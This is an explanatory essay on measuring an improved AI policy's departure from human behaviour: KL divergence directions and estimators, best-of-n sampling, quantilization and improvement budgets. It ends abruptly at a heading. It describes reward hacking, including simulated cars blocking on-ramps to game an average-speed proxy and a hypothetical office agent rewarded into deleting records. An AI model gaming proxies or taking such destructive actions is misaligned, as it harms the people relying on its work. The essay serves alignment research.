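# Measuring How Far an Improved Policy Has Moved from Human Behavior

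## The human reference, the improved policy and the improvement budget

An AI system can learn to act by predicting what people would do in its place and imitating them. Such a system picks up human caution along with human skill, but its performance stops at roughly the human level, and often below it. Developers therefore tend to shift the system toward actions that score higher on some measure of value. If the shift is small, the argument goes, the system keeps most of the safety of imitation. That argument requires measuring the size of the shift, and different measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

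### Policies, trajectories and imitators

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) instead treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action, and uses a reward function to score the response. The two views are consistent because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

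A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one task or conversation. For an agent that does office work, a trajectory might be 10,000 tokens long and include everything from the request to the last reply, including the files the agent opens and the records it edits.

An *imitator* is a model that has learned to predict human behavior. The usual training method, behavioral cloning, adjusts the model to give the acts in a human record the highest possible probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines the goal by its consequences: with the imitator in charge, events should unfold much as they would have with the human demonstrator in charge. The paper proves a version of this for the imitator it presents. If an event would have been unlikely under the demonstrator, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound. The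 proof depends on an unusual feature of the design. The more the imitator's leading hypotheses about the demonstrator disagree, the more often it hands the decision back to the demonstrator.

*One-step improvement* starts from the imitator and changes it once. The developer first estimates how well each action would turn out if the imitator acted from then on, and then raises the probability of the actions with the better estimates. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared this with methods that repeat the cycle, using recorded data from simulated robots, and found that one step usually performed better. On one dataset of hopping behavior of medium quality, plain imitation scored 49.8, a single step with a penalty for departing from the imitator scored 83.3, and several such steps scored 53.0. They attribute the weaker results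 of repetition to the scarcity of recorded examples of what the changed policy does, and to errors in the value estimates, which each round of optimization exploits and passes on to the next. Repetition did better on some of the data from random behavior, where a policy gains little by staying close to the behavior it imitates.

### Two ways to improve on an imitator

Exponential reweighting multiplies the imitator's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's score divided by a temperature, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With p for the imitator, π for the improved policy, r for the score and β for the temperature, the probability of response y to prompt x becomes

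π(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Suppose the imitator writes one of two drafts with equal probability, and the drafts score 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the better draft appears 73% of the time, at 0.5 it appears 88% of the time, and at 0.1 the worse draft has all but disappeared.

The formula gives the policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the imitator, which is the average log of the ratio between the new probability π and the imitator's probability p. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the sum at one, which gives log(π/p) = (r − λ − β)/β. Solving for π gives p times exp(r/β), times a factor that does not depend on the response and so belongs in the rescaling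 constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the objective to work from 2017, which called it "conservative fine-tuning". The objective is also the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chat models on human ratings, although the training only approximates the exact solution.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the imitator. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as drawing n independent responses from the reference model, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. In the two-draft example, best-of-n returns the worse draft only if all n draws are that draft, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so four draws yield the better draft 94% of the time. For a longer list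 of responses, all with different scores, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely, because the response must first appear among the n draws. Exponential reweighting has no such limit. The increase depends on how far a response's score exceeds the others, so an extreme score can produce an extreme increase. The two methods are still closely related. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a hybrid that picks one of the n draws at random, with a temperature setting how strongly it favors high scores. As n grows, the hybrid's output distribution converges to that of exponential reweighting, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

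Neither method can produce a response to which the imitator gives zero probability. Improvement by sampling therefore requires that the imitator can already produce good responses, which *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats as the central premise. More selection does not always help. Huang (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with a large n suffers from reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

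### Why limit the departure

Human acts have a known record. People have done office work for a long time, and their employers have a fair idea of what goes wrong and how often. Trust in human acts can be quite narrow. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the humans avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they are trustworthy in every respect. Nobody needs to vouch for each separate act, either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it, whereas a hard search for the apple that scores best on some flawed test might find the rotten one.

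The other reason is that the score may differ from what people value. Developers can seldom write down everything they care about, so they optimize a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations some base policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. The two rewards may differ by any amount for situations and actions that are rare or absent under that policy.

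The clearest case is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which is sensible for ordinary driving. With no limit on optimization, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic and raised the average speed but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Nobody had reason to notice this flaw in the proxy because human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good. On the true measure, where less negative is better, the human-like base policy scored −2.28 thousand and the optimized one −57.38 thousand. The best policy with a penalty for departing from the base policy scored −1.15 thousand, so the penalty prevented the disaster and still allowed a large gain.

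Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reach the same conclusion by considering the worst case. A correlation measured on the reference policy's behavior does not constrain the true reward for actions that policy never takes, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad. In language models the proxy is often a trained reward model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the region where that model was trained.

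Neither reason shows how much departure is acceptable, or even that a little is better than none. The best analysis of that question concerns *quantilization*, a method that ranks human acts by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the main result, which is that the expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most 10 times that from picking from the whole distribution, and from the top 1% at most 100 times. This is because an act in the top tenth becomes at most ten times as likely, so any harm it does can become at most ten times as frequent.

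Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization is the right compromise between imitation and full optimization. Carey splits the true value of an act into the score the developer wrote down and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages no worse than −k over human acts. An informal post, *when to use quantilization*, defends this assumption on the grounds that teachers may forget to list some failures in the reward but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If hidden effects can be very bad but only modestly good, quantilization has the best guarantee of any strategy. If the hidden harm has a known limit, either pure imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee, and a compromise does worse. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything,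 because the acts that the improved policy dropped may have carried a hidden benefit that made up for a hidden harm in the acts it kept.

So the case for a small departure assumes that the unlisted consequences of an act are more often disasters than windfalls. That seems right for an office agent, since few of the unlisted side effects of a task like filing are very good.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In all three, the full optimizer gamed the proxy and did badly on the true measure, and quantilizers beat it. A quantilizer that used the top 1% did substantially better than plain imitation on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

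### Which human?

Distance from human behavior must be measured from a particular *human reference*, a term that can mean three things. The first is the people themselves, but nobody can observe the probabilities of their acts. The second is a dataset of what some of them did, which is finite and leaves out most rare acts. If people make a certain mistake in one task in a million, a record of 100,000 tasks will most likely not include it. The third is a model trained on the dataset. It assigns a probability to any act, including acts that nobody has ever performed.

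In language-model work, the reference is usually a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies it as the supervised fine-tuned model, which has been trained on example responses but not yet on rewards. The traffic experiment also used a model, taking a standard mathematical model of driving as its human-like base policy.

When the reference is a model trained to imitate people, a policy's distance from the model can differ from its distance from the people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that imitators play chess, Go and Diplomacy worse than the humans they learned from. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a search for good moves to such an imitator, with a penalty for departing from it. In chess and Go, the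 resulting player was stronger than the imitator and predicted human moves more accurately, so moving away from the model had brought it closer to the people. A policy can also stay close to the imitator while moving away from the people, since an imitator may give real probability to actions that those people would never take.

Every measure of departure from human behavior also depends on which people serve as the reference. Carey's demonstrators were the experimenter on one task, the experimenter and a student volunteer on another, and the players in a public dataset of Atari games on the last. All of these count as "human", but they are very different references. For office work, the choice might be between the average clerk, an expert and a single employee whose transcripts are available. Suppose the average clerk makes a certain mistake once in a million tasks and the expert once in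 ten million. An agent that makes it once in a hundred tasks is then 10,000 times as prone to it as the average clerk and 100,000 times as prone as the expert. The choice affects style differently. If one clerk in ten writes in a clipped, telegraphic manner, an agent that always writes that way stays well within the group's behavior but may be extremely far from the one colleague who writes in full paragraphs.

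### The improvement budget and three policies

An *improvement budget* is a preset limit on how far the improved policy may depart from the human reference. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses the term when asking whether a given budget works better as one step or as several smaller ones. On simulated walking tasks, over a middle range of total step sizes, chains of four steps averaged 79.9 and single steps averaged 41.9. This complicates the earlier finding that favored one step, but the value estimates in this comparison also changed with the number of steps.

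The total step size in these experiments is a setting in the training objective, and as Choi and colleagues point out, it does not measure how far the actions move. The temperature β has the same problem. Multiplying every score by ten while leaving β unchanged moves the policy as far as dividing β by ten would with the original scores. The n of best-of-n and the top fraction of a quantilizer are closer to real limits, because each caps how much likelier any act can become. But that is only one measure of distance, and someone has to choose a measure before setting a budget.

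The office agent example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose people doing the agent's 10,000-token tasks permanently delete records in one task in a million, and consider three improved policies.

Policy A deletes records in 1% of tasks and is otherwise unchanged. Over a million tasks, people would do this about once and Policy A does it about 10,000 times. A fairly ordinary fault in the proxy could produce this policy. For example, a proxy that penalizes overdue entries gives an empty database a high score. If it scores all normal trajectories alike but gives those with a deletion a bonus of about 9.2 times the temperature, exponential reweighting yields exactly Policy A. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10,000 draws per task to reach the same deletion rate.

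Policy B writes in a different style from the human clerks throughout each task, with different greetings, sentence lengths and turns of phrase, but it deletes records no more often than people do.

Policy C picks at random from the best-scoring 10% of human trajectories, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Each trajectory in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. Policy C therefore deletes records in anywhere from zero tasks in a million, if no human deletions fall in the top tenth, to ten, if all of them do.

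People would disagree about which of A, B and C has moved furthest from the people it started from. Someone who read ten transcripts from each would pick B on the first page, and would most likely not see any of A's deletions. Whoever is responsible for the lost records would pick A. C's transcripts would look like the work of good clerks, although nine-tenths of what people do never appears in them.

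## Per-token KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a language model has moved from its reference. Developers penalize it during training and measure it afterwards. At each position in a text, the improved policy and the reference each assign a probability to every possible next token, and the divergence compares these two distributions. The *per-token* figure is the average over positions, normally in text that the improved policy has written.

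### The two directions

For a single position, with π for the improved policy and p for the reference, the divergence is

KL(π || p) = Σ π(token) · ln(π(token) / p(token))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the unit is the nat. It is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an office agent has found a duplicate record, and its vocabulary at this point contains only three tokens. One improved policy deletes the record far more often than people do, and another almost always archives it.

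| Token | Human reference | Deleting policy | Archiving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| merge | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| delete | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

For the deleting policy, the three terms are 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.60) = −0.09, 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.39) = −0.08 and 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.01) = 0.60, which add up to 0.43 nats. The sum for the archiving policy is 0.44 nats, so the two policies seem to have moved about equally far.

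Swapping π and p changes the comparison. KL(p || π) is 0.18 nats for the deleting policy and 1.13 nats for the archiving policy, which now looks six times as distant. KL(π || p) weights each log-ratio by how often the improved policy picks the token, so it penalizes actions that are unlikely under the reference, whereas KL(p || π) weights it by how often people pick the token, so it penalizes dropping things that people do. Either direction can be infinite. Policy C, which never produces nine-tenths of human trajectories, has a KL(π || p) of only ln 10 = 2.3 nats per task but an infinite KL(p || π).

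Papers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but they disagree about which is which. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) follows the more common usage, in which KL(improved || reference) is the reverse divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(reference || improved).

The choice of direction also affects how freely a policy can explore. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the two directions as penalties that kept a model close to a rough reference derived from its own current behavior. KL(reference || improved) gave clearly better performance, because it penalized the model only for discarding plausible tokens and otherwise let it explore. That freedom is a drawback in an improvement budget, which is meant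 to limit new behavior.

### The penalty on reward

The usual penalty is β times KL(improved || reference). Training approaches the exact solution, exponential reweighting, by trial and error. The policy writes a response, a reward function scores it, and the training program subtracts β times the log of the response's likelihood ratio. It then makes responses with a high net score more likely and repeats. With β at 0.1, a response 20 times as likely as under the reference loses 0.3 points, and one 400 times as likely loses 0.6. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 0.07 points to the penalty, however far the policy has already moved.

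Reversing the direction of the penalty changes the best policy, which Tang and Munos write as π = βp/(λ − r), where r is the reward and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy takes less probability away from the alternatives that people use. In the example of two equally likely drafts with scores of 0 and 1, a β of 0.1 leaves the worse draft with 4.8% of the probability, whereas the usual penalty leaves it with 0.005%.

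It protects much less against rare acts with high scores. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how one strategy can crowd out the rest during training, derives that if the best-scoring option beats every other by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β/Δ of their original probability. This limit holds however rare the best-scoring option was initially.

For the office agent, a bonus of 9.2β produces Policy A under the usual penalty, with deletions in 1% of tasks, but the same bonus produces deletions in 89% of tasks under the reversed penalty. KL(reference || improved) weights the deletion by its human frequency of one in a million, so making deletions common adds almost nothing to the penalty directly. Nearly all of the penalty comes from reducing the combined probability of everything else to 11%.

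### Estimating the divergence from samples

For whole texts, nobody can compute the divergence exactly, because the sum would run over every possible text. Developers instead draw samples from the improved policy and average some quantity over them. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that became the standard reference, compared three such quantities. With r for the reference probability divided by the improved policy's probability, they are

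- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½(ln r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

The first estimator is the plain log-ratio from the definition. It is correct on average, or *unbiased*, but it is negative for every sample that is more likely under the reference than under the improved policy, so its average converges slowly. The second is never negative, but it is biased. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to the log-ratio. That term averages zero over samples from the improved policy, so k3 remains unbiased, and since ln r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative.

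For the deleting policy in the three-token example, the values are:

| Sampled token | How often | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| merge | 0.30 | −0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| delete | 0.20 | 3.00 | 4.49 | 2.05 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

Here k2 is more than twice the true value, because one of the likelihood ratios is large. It is far more accurate when the two policies are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. On average, k2 was off by 0.2%. With a true divergence of 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average, and k3 had the smallest standard deviation. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

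That conclusion can fail for language models. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained a small model that wrote movie reviews to write positive ones, then estimated how far it had moved. With one sample per prompt, the plain log-ratio gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole reviews, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The retrained model occasionally wrote a negative review, to which the original model assigned a much higher probability. This made r enormous, and numerical errors also shifted the average. k3 is therefore least reliable when the improved policy has nearly stopped doing something that the reference does often.

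According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy being measured. On tokens from any other source, such as a file of human transcripts, the formula still gives a plausible, nonnegative number, but that number doesn't estimate KL in either direction.

Amini and colleagues proposed a better method. To choose a token, a language model computes probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so the divergence at that position can be an exact sum like the ones above. Their estimator samples texts, computes the exact divergence at every position, and adds up the results. This is an example of Rao–Blackwellization, a classical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average, given what is already known. They proved that the estimator is unbiased and never noisier than the plain log-ratio. It also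 adds little work, since the model already computes the vocabulary's probabilities when generating the text.

In the movie-review test, the new estimator cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. It also helped in training. Eighteen models were trained with each estimator at various penalty weights. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% had used the new estimator, and among those with a divergence below 5 nats, 95% had.

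The difference is larger for a policy like A. If one token in each task decides whether the agent deletes the records, the true divergence is 0.082 nats per task. A sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no deletions, in which case k1 gives −0.01 and k3 gives 0.00005. The exact sum gives 0.082 from a single task, because it includes the 1% probability of deletion whether or not the agent picks it. The exact sum loses this advantage if the agent reaches the decision only after an unusual series of steps, since the sampled texts may then never include the position where the decision is made.

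### A good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training requires the divergence's *gradient* as well as its value. The gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would increase the divergence fastest. Many programs compute it by including one of the sample estimates in the *loss*, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and differentiating the loss automatically. Tang and Munos showed that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is unbiased. Changing the policy affects the divergence by altering both the log-ratios of the texts already drawn and which texts the policy will draw. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

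Only k2 gives the correct gradient, even though it is the biased estimator. The gradient of k1 averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without holding the policy near the reference. k3 gives the gradient of KL(reference || improved), which is the KL in the opposite direction from the one intended. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results. All of k3's pull toward the reference comes from the r − 1 term, which Schulman had added only to reduce noise.

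The k3 case matters most in practice because GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for training models to reason, uses k3 in the loss. A developer using GRPO can report KL(improved || reference) accurately while the penalty limits something closer to KL(reference || improved). With the office agent's deletion bonus, deletions would occur in 1% of tasks under a penalty on the first divergence and 89% under a penalty on the second. Training can reinforce deletions only after one has been sampled, though, and at a rate of one in a million that might never happen.

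How much the error matters depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems with a penalty, the k2 and k3 gradients produced about the same trade-off between reward and divergence. They suspect the two gradients point in nearly the same direction when the policy stays close to its reference. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 gradient made little progress. The divergence fell even faster when they included each token's effect on later tokens, which a purely token-by-token loss leaves out.

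The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters when every likelihood ratio is near one. Schulman points out that a large family of divergences have the same shape when two distributions are almost equal. But a small average divergence does not guarantee that every ratio is near one, so direction can still matter. The divergence between Policy A and the reference is only 0.082 nats per task in one direction, but it is 0.010 in the other, about an eighth as large.

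Shah and colleagues tested how a model's performance changes when k1 or k3 is placed in the loss or in the reward. In the reward, the program subtracts the estimate from the score without differentiating it. In theory, only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient when the training data come from the current policy. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems. Training was often unstable with k1 in the loss, and it partly or completely collapsed with k3 in the reward at every penalty weight they tried. It was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward, and k1 in the reward performed better. For one model at a low penalty weight, its advantage over k3 in the loss averaged 6% on math and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training material. For the other model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

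One remedy is to return to the older practice in training from human feedback, which puts k1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another, which reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2. Both remedies make training follow the intended measure. A separate problem is whether an average over tokens is the right measure, which depends on where in a text the divergence lies.

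### Where the divergence falls within a text

An average of 0.01 nats per token could mean 0.01 nats at every position, or 1 nat at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Studies of trained models have mostly found something like the second pattern.

An early study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), compared chat models with the untuned base models behind them. For 1,000 queries, it checked how the base model ranked each token in the chat model's answers. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These tokens largely reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The facts in the answers mostly came from positions where the two models agreed. The KL divergence also shrank as the reply went on.

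Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same concentration in safety training. On a set of harmful requests and answers, safety-trained models diverged from their base versions much more over the first few tokens than later on. The models had mainly learned to open with a refusal. One of them began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" to its untuned base model, the share of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. A change to a few tokens can therefore determine the character of the hundreds that follow. Those later tokens add little to the divergence because both models continue in much the same way once the opening is in place.

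This pattern depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, training in stages suppressed these tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method for learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

The most detailed evidence on reinforcement learning comes from *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained to solve math problems, using text that the trained versions generated. The distributions barely changed at more than 83% of token positions in one version, even though it was trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% in the other, which had tighter constraints. Where the distributions differed, the trained model's most likely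 token was usually among the base model's top three. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The team then tested whether the few changed positions caused the improvement. They let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's only where the two diverged strongly. For the more constrained version, replacing about 38 tokens per response, or 4%, raised accuracy on a math competition from 8% to more than 25%, matching the trained model. The reverse experiment put about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses, and accuracy fell back to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. The number of changed tokens and how odd each one looks are therefore poor guides to how much the outcome will change.

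*Sparse but Critical* measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and the team chose it partly to keep extreme values from dominating the statistics. That is sensible for describing typical positions, but it removes information useful for an improvement budget. Once the improved policy does an act routinely, the divergence is almost the same whether humans would do it one time in a thousand or one time in a million.

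Researchers disagree somewhat about which positions change. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained models using only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain, and found that these tokens accounted for most of the gain in reasoning. This suggests that training mainly settles choices the model was already uncertain about. But the less constrained model in *Sparse but Critical* also changed some predictions about which the base model had been confident. Those changes are more worrying in an agent that started as an imitator of people, because when people almost never choose an act, a good imitator confidently predicts that they won't.

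### Forgetting

The per-token average does track some broad side effects of training. The best evidence comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied *forgetting*, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up objects, then tested both on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, but reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

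KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for most of this difference. In a small experiment, the researchers took a network that could recognize handwritten digits and clothing and trained it further to tell whether digits were odd or even. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. For the language models, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the 96% figure for several kinds of training without mentioning that it comes from the small experiment.

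The researchers also checked whether the divergence itself mattered or just reflected the training method. For the digit task, they worked out which correct labels would require the smallest divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it moves the model less. It reweights answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples can pull the model toward answers it would rarely have produced. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward finds the closest policy that always passes. If a model already passes half the time, that policy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, away.

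Other measures of change did worse in the small experiment. KL(improved || reference) explained 93% of the variation, compared with 96% for KL(reference || improved). Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, explained 80%, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. The lead for KL(reference || improved) makes some sense, since forgetting means no longer doing things the original model did, but three percentage points on one toy task is weak evidence for preferring one direction.

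Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a shift on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Their results are still a good reason to monitor KL. They concern average performance on standard tests, which a measure averaged over tokens is well suited to predict. However, a model that behaved badly in one task in a hundred could score almost the same on all of those tests as one that did not.

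### Policy A and Policy B

Policy A's higher rate of deletions accounts for all of its divergence, which is 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats per task. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.000008 nats per token.

Policy B, which differs from people only in style, might well average 0.01 nats per token. This is a small change. A policy would reach that figure if, at every token, people were evenly split between two wordings and the policy chose one of them 57% of the time. Yet by this measure Policy B is about 1,200 times as far from the human reference as Policy A. A KL penalty during training would be larger for Policy B by the same factor, so it would discourage changes in greetings and sentence length much more strongly than the deletions.

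Policy A would still have the lower per-token divergence even if it deleted the records in every task. Its divergence would then be ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats per task, or 0.0014 nats per token, about a seventh of Policy B's.

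## Divergence over whole trajectories

People who rely on an office agent care about what happens over a whole task, but a per-token average describes only how the agent picks one token at a time. The alternative measure compares how likely each entire trajectory is under the improved policy and under the human reference. A simple identity connects the two measures.

### The chain rule

Write a trajectory as s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to s_T, a_T, where each s is a situation and each a is an action. The policy chooses the actions. The environment, which here means the records system and the colleagues who answer emails, determines each next situation. With e for the environment's probabilities, the probability of the trajectory under the improved policy is

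P_π = e(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · e(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

The probability under the reference, P_p, is the same product with p in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels every e, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The log of what remains is the sum of ln(π(a_t | s_t) / p(a_t | s_t)) over all the steps. In any one situation, the average of that term over the actions the improved policy picks is just the KL divergence there. Averaging over whole trajectories therefore gives

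KL(P_π || P_p) = average over π's trajectories of Σ KL(π(· | s_t) || p(· | s_t))

By the chain rule, the divergence between trajectories is the expected sum of the per-step divergences in the situations that the improved policy reaches. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) uses the same rule for the divergence in the other direction, where the situations come from the older policy that generated the training text.

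Because the e terms cancel, computing the divergence doesn't require a model of the records system. They cancel only if the environment is the same for both policies. If the human clerks worked with an older version of the software, the e terms differ, and a comparison of whole trajectories would also include the difference between the two versions. The cancellation also means that the divergence doesn't depend on the consequences of an action. Deleting a scratch file and deleting the payroll add equally to the divergence if the agent has become more prone to both by the same amount.

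### Totals and averages

An average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 10,000-token task. The log of the likelihood ratio then averages 10, so a trajectory sampled from the improved policy is typically around e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the reference. Anyone who could compute both probabilities could usually tell from one transcript which policy had produced it. Best-of-n sampling makes no trajectory more than n times as likely as under the reference, so its divergence never exceeds ln n, and reaching 10 nats would take more than 22,000 attempts per task.

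Policy A diverges by 0.082 nats per task, Policy C by 2.3 and Policy B by 100. The order matches the per-token order because all three write texts of the same length.

A cap on the average divergence per token allows more total divergence over longer trajectories. At 0.001 nats per token, a 100-token reply has a total of 0.1 nats and a 10,000-token task has 10. If all of the divergence came from deleting records more often, 0.1 nats could raise the deletion rate from one task in a million to about 1.2% of tasks, and 10 nats could raise it to about 76%.

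A policy can also lower its average divergence per token by writing more. If the policy that deletes the records in every task adds 90,000 tokens of notes to its usual 10,000, and the notes match human ones exactly, its average falls from 0.0014 nats per token to 0.00014, even though it still deletes the records in every task.

The total has the opposite problem. Policy B's style is equally unusual on every page, but its total divergence grows with the length of the text, so a fixed limit per task could allow the style in a short task and forbid it in a long one. The average is better for measuring habits that run through a whole text, and the total for acts that matter even if they happen once.

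Even the per-token average is ambiguous when tasks vary in length. Suppose one 10,000-token task has a total divergence of 10 nats, and 100 short replies of 100 tokens have 1 nat each. Pooling all the tokens gives 110 nats over 20,000 tokens, or 0.0055 nats per token. Averaging the 101 per-task averages gives 0.0099, because the long task gets the same weight as one short reply.

### Human text and the policy's own text

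Developers often have a file of human transcripts, and they can run both models over it to compute the exact divergence at every position. But the chain rule sums over the situations that the improved policy reaches, not the ones that people reached in the transcripts. The result combines human situations with the improved policy's choices, so it is not the trajectory divergence in either direction.

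Divergence can be much larger when measured on the policy's own trajectories than on human transcripts. Suppose clerks open an old archive in one task in a thousand, and the improved policy opens it in half of its tasks. Inside the archive, the policy's behavior diverges from the clerks' by 50 nats, and everywhere else it matches the reference. The decision to open the archive contributes 2.8 nats. On the policy's own trajectories, its behavior inside contributes half of 50, for a total of 27.8 nats. On human transcripts, that behavior contributes only a thousandth of 50, and the total is 2.8. Human transcripts can therefore show that the policy makes an unusual choice, but they show very little of what it does afterwards.

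Measuring on the policy's own text is also prone to numerical error. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model parameters. In models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks handle it. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of program on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the likelihood ratio was most volatile for improbable tokens. An apparent change in the probability of a rare act may therefore be partly numerical noise.

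### Small departures add up

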